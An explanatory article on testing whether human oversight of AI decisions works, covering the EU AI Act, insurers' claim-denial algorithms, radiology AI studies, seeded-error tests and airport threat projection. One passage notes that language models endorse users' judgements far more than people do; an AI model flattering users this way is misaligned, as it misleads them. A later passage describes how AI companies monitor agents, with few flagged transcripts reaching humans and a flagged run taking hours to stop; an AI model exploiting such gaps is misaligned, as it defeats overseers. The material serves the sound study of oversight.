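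A study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre suggests that this problem extends beyond badly run schemes. In its experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions, participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to be fair than from a biased one, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. A reviewer may therefore do what her employer wants and still fail to protect the applicant.

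Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that professional expertise develops through relationships, so a reviewer's ability to oversee an AI depends on her colleagues, the system's developers and the people affected by her decisions. For example, a doctor who gets confident answers from an AI may stop consulting a colleague who could tell her that the tool often misreads scans from the new machine.

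Banks cites a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred models that agreed with them. She fears that professionals who get used to such agreement will become less willing to accept criticism from colleagues. Her essay does not test whether stronger working relationships lead reviewers to catch more errors. It does draw attention to those relationships, which Article 14 leaves out, since a system could give the doctor all five abilities and still leave her to work alone.

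### Algorithms and denied health claims in the United States

American health insurers provide a good test of these arguments because, long before the current concern about AI, many states required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejected it on medical grounds. In March 2023, Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported in ProPublica on how Cigna met that requirement. A program called PxDx checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one for which Cigna considered the treatment justified. If it was not, the claim went to a Cigna doctor for rejection.

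According to internal documents the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, the denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes per claim. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the program was a simple sorting tool for common, low-cost procedures and helped pay doctors faster. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. That matters, but a patient could still receive an unexpected bill.

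A second dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with earlier ones. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. His family says the insurer stopped paying for his nursing home care after 19 days, although his doctors thought he needed more. They say they then paid at least $12,000 a month for about a year.

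Patients of both insurers have gone to court, and it is easy to confuse what they allege with what judges have decided:

| | UnitedHealth | Cigna |
|---|---|---|
| Main allegation | The insurer let nH Predict override the judgement of patients' doctors | Cigna's doctors rejected claims without examining them individually |
| Company's reply | The tool helps to plan care and does not decide coverage | The program only sorts claims, and its use is lawful |
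| Early ruling | February 2025: contract claims could proceed, but Medicare law displaced most of the others | March 2025: part of the case could proceed |

Both rulings came at a stage when judges assume the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decide whether those claims would support a legal case. Neither judge found that an algorithm had wrongly denied anyone's care. The UnitedHealth case then moved to the exchange of evidence, which should show how much the tool influenced decisions.

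The UnitedHealth complaint also makes the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has an error rate of 90 per cent. That is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the same complaint says only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. If patients appealed against 20 of every 10,000 denials and won 18 times, we would still know almost nothing about the other 9,980. Those who appeal probably have stronger cases than average, so the true error rate could be far lower. It could still be high enough to matter, since many people with good cases never appeal.

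The wider market shows the same pattern. The research organisation KFF found that private Medicare insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed against 11.7 per cent of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those they reconsidered, or about 9.6 per cent of all denials. This supports the view that review works better once someone has objected and supplied evidence. It also suggests that the first review often missed something or lacked necessary information.

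Several states have responded with stricter laws. Since January 2025, California has barred AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician competent in the relevant field may make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. An Arizona law in force since July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, using independent judgement and not relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. Texas forbids insurers to use an automated system to make such a denial, even in part.

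Whether a quick approval counts as review depends on the wording of the law. A doctor who clicks to approve a batch of 50 denials might satisfy a rule that a doctor must sign each one, but she would not satisfy California's law, because she cannot consider a patient's history in a second or so. California sets no minimum time, however, so a regulator would still have to find out what she read, perhaps from software logs that record whether she opened the file.

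The state laws also leave out many patients. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most American workers who get insurance through their jobs. It also overrides most state rules for private Medicare plans like Lokken's. Since 2024, federal regulations have required those plans to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. A suitably qualified clinician must also review any denial made on medical grounds.

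In the court cases, the most useful protection has so far come from the insurers' own documents. UnitedHealth stated in its policies that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and Cigna's plans referred to a decision by a medical director. The plaintiffs can therefore argue that the insurers broke their promises by leaving decisions to an algorithm or to a doctor who merely clicked a button. An insurer could weaken this argument in future by rewriting its documents.

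### What critics and defenders both ask for

Despite some differences, Green and the EDPS agree that a person's presence is not enough. The EDPS denies that human review can make up for a defective system, and it recommends institutional checks such as public evaluation and approval before use, much as Green does. Both would want a reviewer to have enough time, authority, information and competence to change the result.

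European law covers the last three of these, at least on paper. The AI Act requires authority and competence in Article 26, and information in Articles 13 and 14, but it omits time. Suppose a caseworker has seven hours a day to review 120 benefit claims, which gives her three and a half minutes for each. If she needs ten minutes to open the records and check a fraud rating, she can properly review only 42. Her employer would have to hire almost two more caseworkers for every one it has, or send her about a third as many claims. It could do neither and still appoint her as overseer, train her and give her full authority.

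An employer may also give reviewers authority but put them at a disadvantage when they use it. In an opinion article for The Next Web, *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) argues that the AI Act requires a person who can override the system, while workplaces penalise people for doing so. She offers little direct evidence, but the Polish job centres fit her description. Reviewers who override the system have to justify their decision and fall behind on their cases, but they are unlikely to be questioned if they agree with it.

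The remaining disagreement is over whether public bodies must show that human oversight works before they use a system. Article 27 of the AI Act will require a public body to describe its oversight arrangements before it first uses many kinds of high-risk system, but not to show that they work. Under Green's proposal, a benefits office could not use software to rate claimants until it had evidence that its caseworkers catch the software's mistakes. That would delay some useful systems and require a reliable way to measure how well caseworkers catch mistakes.

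## How to test whether human oversight works

To judge whether reviewers catch an AI's mistakes, an organisation has to define success and then collect evidence that could reveal failure. Counting how often reviewers override the system proves very little by itself, although it is the easiest method.

### What counts as success

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims of oversight, and each needs a different test. If people only have to take over when the AI fails, the organisation can switch the AI off for a while and see how they cope. If they have to detect errors in a system that appears to work, the test needs cases where the AI is known to be wrong. If the person and the AI should do better together than either would alone, the organisation has to compare their joint performance with that of the person alone and the AI alone.

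Schlicker and colleagues suggest two minimum standards and would accept oversight that meets either. The person and the AI together should get more cases right than the AI alone, or at least do no worse than the person would without AI. Oversight can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose a doctor gets 80 of 100 cases right by herself. If she gets 85 right with an AI that gets 90 right alone, the AI has helped her, but it would do better by itself. If the AI gets only 60 right alone and she gets 70 right with its help, she is correcting some of its mistakes but would do better without it. Both patterns appeared in the heart-sound experiment.

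A hospital needs to compare doctors working with AI against the alternative it would otherwise use, which may be the AI deciding alone or doctors working without AI.

Some human–AI pairs pass both tests. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* reports errors in reading scans for blood clots in the lung. The AI alone made 43 errors, radiologists alone made 29, and radiologists with the AI made seven. At least one author is affiliated with an imaging-AI company, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

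### Four possible outcomes

When a reviewer checks a yes-or-no answer from an AI, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Reviewer follows the AI | Reviewer overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Correct output kept | Correct output spoiled |
| AI wrong | Error missed | Error caught |

Three measures follow from this table:

- The *override rate* is the number of outputs spoiled and errors caught, divided by all cases.
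- The *share of AI errors caught* is the number of errors caught, divided by all the AI's errors.
- The *share of correct outputs spoiled* is the number of outputs spoiled, divided by all the AI's correct outputs.

An organisation needs to measure how often reviewers reject correct outputs as well as how often they catch errors, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Where more than two answers are possible, it also has to check the final answer, since a reviewer may replace one mistake with another.

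How often experts override an AI depends partly on how often it is wrong. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, radiologists' reports differed at least partly from the AI's output in 84 per cent of 650 scans because the AI performed poorly. The radiologist who settled the differences nearly always sided with the reports.

A falling rejection rate is just as ambiguous. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* reports that radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the lung clots an AI flagged in its first year of use and 12 per cent in the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or stopped checking them. The study also recorded how often radiologists moved the mouse over the AI's alerts. Radiologists who did this for 8 per cent of alerts agreed with 81 per cent of the flagged clots, as did those who did it for 45 per cent. The researchers suggest that the first group was bypassing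 the AI and the second was examining its output closely.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not really reviewing it. A lack of overrides is a useful warning sign only when the reviewer has handled enough cases. If an AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who handles 200 has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no errors, in which case even a perfect reviewer would override nothing.

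### A study of 32,501 scans

The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites a study from Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, as evidence of the value of human judgement. In the study, published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, radiologists read 32,501 scans with software from the company Aidoc that looks for clots in the lung. They overrode the AI in about 2 per cent of cases and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases.

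Iversen (2026) reports in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* that the radiologists and the AI agreed on 97.8 per cent of scans. Chest specialists reviewed the disagreements and sided with the radiologist in 88.7 per cent of them. The figure was 85.6 per cent when only the AI had flagged a clot and 89.8 per cent when only the radiologist had reported one.

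This is good evidence that the radiologists did better than the AI would have done alone. Removing the radiologist would have changed nothing where the two agreed, so only the disagreements matter. The radiologists were right in roughly 630 of the approximately 700 disagreements and wrong in 80, a net gain of about 550 correct scans.

The study does not show what share of the AI's errors the radiologists caught. The specialists reviewed only disagreements, so if the AI and a radiologist missed the same clot, nobody recorded an error. An AI error became known only when a radiologist disagreed with the AI, so the radiologists necessarily caught 100 per cent of the known errors. Iversen also quotes a finding that radiologists using the AI detected 99.2 per cent of clots, but that figure is probably too high because it leaves out clots that both missed.

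In a hypothetical example, a reviewer handles 1,000 cases, overrides the AI in 20 and is right in 18 of those. The table shows what share of the AI's errors the reviewer would have corrected if the AI had made 20, 50 or 100 errors.

| AI errors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Right answers, AI alone | Right answers, with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 (90%) | 2 | 980 | 996 |
| 50 | 18 (36%) | 32 | 950 | 966 |
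| 100 | 18 (18%) | 82 | 900 | 916 |

In all three rows, the reviewer overrides 2 per cent of the AI's outputs, is right in nine out of ten of those overrides, and gets 16 more cases right than the AI would alone. But she catches nearly all of the AI's errors in the top row and fewer than one in five in the bottom row. In the bottom row, she also does worse with the AI than without it if she would have got 950 cases right on her own. An organisation that looks only at overrides cannot tell the three rows apart.

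The figure of nine in ten is also uncertain. Carey's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* describes an earlier analysis of the same scans, presented in December 2024. It found the radiologist right in 77 per cent of 708 disagreements and the AI right in 163 cases, about twice as many as in the published version. The result evidently depends on how researchers classify and settle the disputed scans. Some disagreements may not have been overrides, since a radiologist could miss a clot without having looked at the AI's result.

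Other studies of disagreements favour the AI:

- In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, the AI was right in 55 per cent of its disagreements with consultants and 67 per cent of those with junior residents.
- *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, an older study from 2023, also concerns lung clots. Radiologists' reports missed 60 clots among 3,316 patients, and the AI missed 23.
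- In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, radiologists who could consult an AI about possible fractures were right in 1,067 of 1,143 cases, while the AI alone was right in 1,075.

The radiologists and the AI disagreed in 144 of the fracture cases. Based on the totals, the radiologists were right in 68 of these and the AI in 76, a small gap that could be chance. The radiologists missed more fractures than the AI (57 versus 37) but raised fewer false alarms. A hospital would have to weigh a missed fracture against an unnecessary plaster cast before deciding which record was better.

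### Tests an organisation can run

Besides examining overrides, an organisation can test human oversight in at least five ways. One is to place known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, among real cases and see whether reviewers catch them.

| Test | What it measures | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Share of known errors that reviewers catch | Preparing realistic cases and keeping them out of real decisions | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
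| Recording the unaided answer | How well reviewers do alone, and which answers they change after seeing the AI's | Extra time on each case | Whether a change was an improvement, until someone learns the truth |
| Blind second review | Errors in cases where the first reviewer and the AI agreed | Another professional's time | Errors that mislead both reviewers |
| Time per case | Whether the reviewer had time to examine the evidence | Very little, if software keeps the times | Whether she used the time well |
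| Asking how an output arose | Whether she knows what the system did | A few minutes, and someone who can check her answer | Whether she would catch a mistake |

Blind second review can supply the number missing from the Northwell study. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which reviewers agreed with the AI. The invented example has 980 such cases. A random sample of 100 would contain about eight missed errors if the AI had made 100 errors, about three if it had made 50, and usually none if it had made 20. A second professional who found most of the errors in the sample could therefore tell the best row of the table from the worst by reading only 100 cases.

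The second reviewer should not see the AI's output or the first reviewer's answer, because either could anchor her. Studies often use a weaker form of blinding. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes Aidoc's study of its own report-drafting software, which covered more than 20,000 cases. Specialists judged the radiologists' reports without knowing which had involved the software. This kept their opinion of AI from affecting their judgments, but someone who reads a finished report may still overlook what it leaves out.

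Later events can sometimes show who was right. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, 3.8 per cent of patients had another scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54 per cent of the later scans. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

Recording unaided answers gives a baseline for comparing the reviewer and AI together with the reviewer alone. But a reviewer who knows the AI's answer is coming may make less effort with her own, which would make the baseline too low and the AI seem more helpful than it is. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends periodic tests without the AI, which would avoid this problem and show whether her skill is declining.

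Time per case is most informative when it is too short for a real review, like the average of 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each denial. A reasonable average can hide a lot of skimming. If a caseworker spends 20 seconds on each of 90 claims and 27 minutes on each of ten others, her average is three minutes. She may have sensibly concentrated on the difficult claims, or she may have approved the 90 unread, and the logs don't show which. Staff who know that managers track their time can also leave a file open while they do something else.

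A test that uses timing also needs to separate review time from waiting time. In the lung-clot data, the time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at about 3.6 hours while each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled. Those hours include waiting, so they do not show whether radiologists spent less time looking at each scan.

The most direct test of situation awareness is to ask reviewers how an output arose. A manager could ask a caseworker which records went into a risk score, or a radiologist whether the software processed every slice of a scan, then check the reply against the system's log. Questions about the model's internal computation are much less useful because there is usually no reliable answer to check against. The manager should start with an open question, because a direct one can suggest that something is wrong.

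*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that maintain the appearance of control. It recommends also examining how often reviewers escalate cases, whether they report near misses, and whether they could change the outcome. A caseworker may catch every error planted to test her, but this protects nobody if her manager reverses her decisions.

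### Planted threats at airports

Airports have been planting errors on this scale the longest. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes how the US aviation regulator introduced software that inserted pictures of guns and other threats into X-ray images of luggage and recorded whether screeners noticed them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that real threats are so rare that screeners otherwise get almost no feedback.

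Threats are also easier to miss when they are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when these appeared in 2 per cent of images than when they appeared in 50 per cent. When targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects in each image and decided sooner that nothing was there. Someone who reviews the output of a very accurate AI is in a similar position, because the errors they are looking for are rare.

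In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The software added a threat image to 2.9 per cent of bags. When a screener pressed the button for a suspected threat, the software immediately showed whether the image was planted. If it was, she had to examine the bag again with the planted image removed.

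Scoring one screener fairly required many images. About 100 gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, and reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average.

Few professionals would see 100 seeded errors quickly. A caseworker who reviews 40 claims a day, with errors seeded in three of every 100, would need about four months. A team of ten working at the same rate would need less than two weeks. If the team catches 60 of the 100 errors, its true detection rate is probably between 50 and 69 per cent, which is precise enough to show that the arrangement has a serious problem. Seeded errors are therefore better for testing a way of working than for ranking employees.

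Scores on planted images also predicted how screeners did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. However, screeners caught 79 per cent of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted images. Some planted images look artificial, and screeners may come to recognise those they have seen before. Average scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from greater skill rather than familiarity with the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90 per cent.

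A hospital could run a similar test by taking an old scan with a confirmed clot, attaching a false AI result of "no clot" and placing it in a radiologist's queue. The software would have to intercept her answer before it reached any patient's record. Copies of mistakes the AI has made would be more realistic than invented ones, though they would not cover new kinds of failure. The hospital would also need to count the correct outputs she rejects, which the airport data did not allow. Otherwise, she could raise her score by rejecting more of everything.

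Reviewers who know that some errors are planted may be more careful than usual, so a test that plants errors only during a short audit will probably overestimate how many errors they catch at other times. If the planting is permanent, some of the extra care may be too, and the test would then also improve oversight.

When a reviewer misses a seeded error, the framework by Gaube and colleagues helps identify the cause. They divide monitoring into having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. Intervening then requires the authority and skill to act, and an action that is feasible in the time available. A radiologist who never opened the slice with the clot needs a different remedy from one who saw the clot but trusted the AI instead. A new display would not help a radiologist who had no time to look.

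### Layers of oversight

Some failures are almost impossible to see one case at a time. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend at least three layers of oversight. In a hospital, they could work like this:

| Layer | Who is responsible | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A radiologist reading one patient's scan | Correct the AI's report |
| Systemic | A safety officer or developer watching results across many patients | Restrict, redesign or retrain the system |
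| Compliance | An officer checking legal and contractual duties | Require changes, including retraining |

Suppose an AI flags clots in 10 per cent of scans, but in only 7 per cent after a software update. A radiologist who reads ten such scans a month would expect one flag a month before the update and 0.7 after it, a difference too small for her to notice. Northwell's network handled about 1,900 scans a month, so its monthly flags would fall from about 190 to 133, far more than chance would normally explain.

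The safety officer would still have to investigate, because fewer patients might have had clots that month. She could also miss a fault that left the total unchanged, for example if the AI overlooked more real clots but raised more false alarms. A front-line radiologist who reports several strange results from the same scanner may spot such a fault before it shows up in the statistics. The layers of oversight therefore depend on someone passing such reports on and someone else having time to read them.

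Northwell's quality programme is a working example of a second layer of review. Carey reports that experts reviewed cases where radiologists and the AI disagreed, and the hospital amended patients' reports where necessary. If the experts also reviewed a sample of cases where the two agreed, they could find errors that both had made.

More layers of oversight can also weaken responsibility if each person assumes another will catch the mistake. Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on four fields, including hiring, by filling in a template that records who monitors what and who may intervene. In the hiring case, this exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the monitoring to the other. Completing a template can reveal such gaps, but it does not measure whether anyone catches errors.

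Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose testing all the layers of oversight together. At AI companies, automated monitors examine the work of AI agents and pass a small part of it to human reviewers. The companies would plant flaws throughout the agents' work and count how many got through the whole process. If the monitors passed on 60 of 100 planted flaws and the reviewers recognised 45 of those, the reviewers would have caught 75 per cent of the flaws they saw, but 55 of the 100 would still have got through.

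Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week on its most-used internal platform, and that people review about 50. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts first, so even excellent reviewers depend on what those systems select.

They also propose measuring how long people take to act. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A test that recorded only whether someone noticed the problem would have counted this as a success.

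### Who publishes results

Few organisations publish figures on how well their reviewers perform. Northwell's are among the most detailed, although they cover only disagreements. Anthropic published its planted-command test, but the participants were paid testers rather than the staff who review its agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of AI companies' human reviewers comparable to the tests those companies have run on their automated monitors. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

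Regulators in other fields already require tests with known answers. US clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the examiner knows but the laboratory does not, alongside samples from real patients, and face sanctions if they do not.
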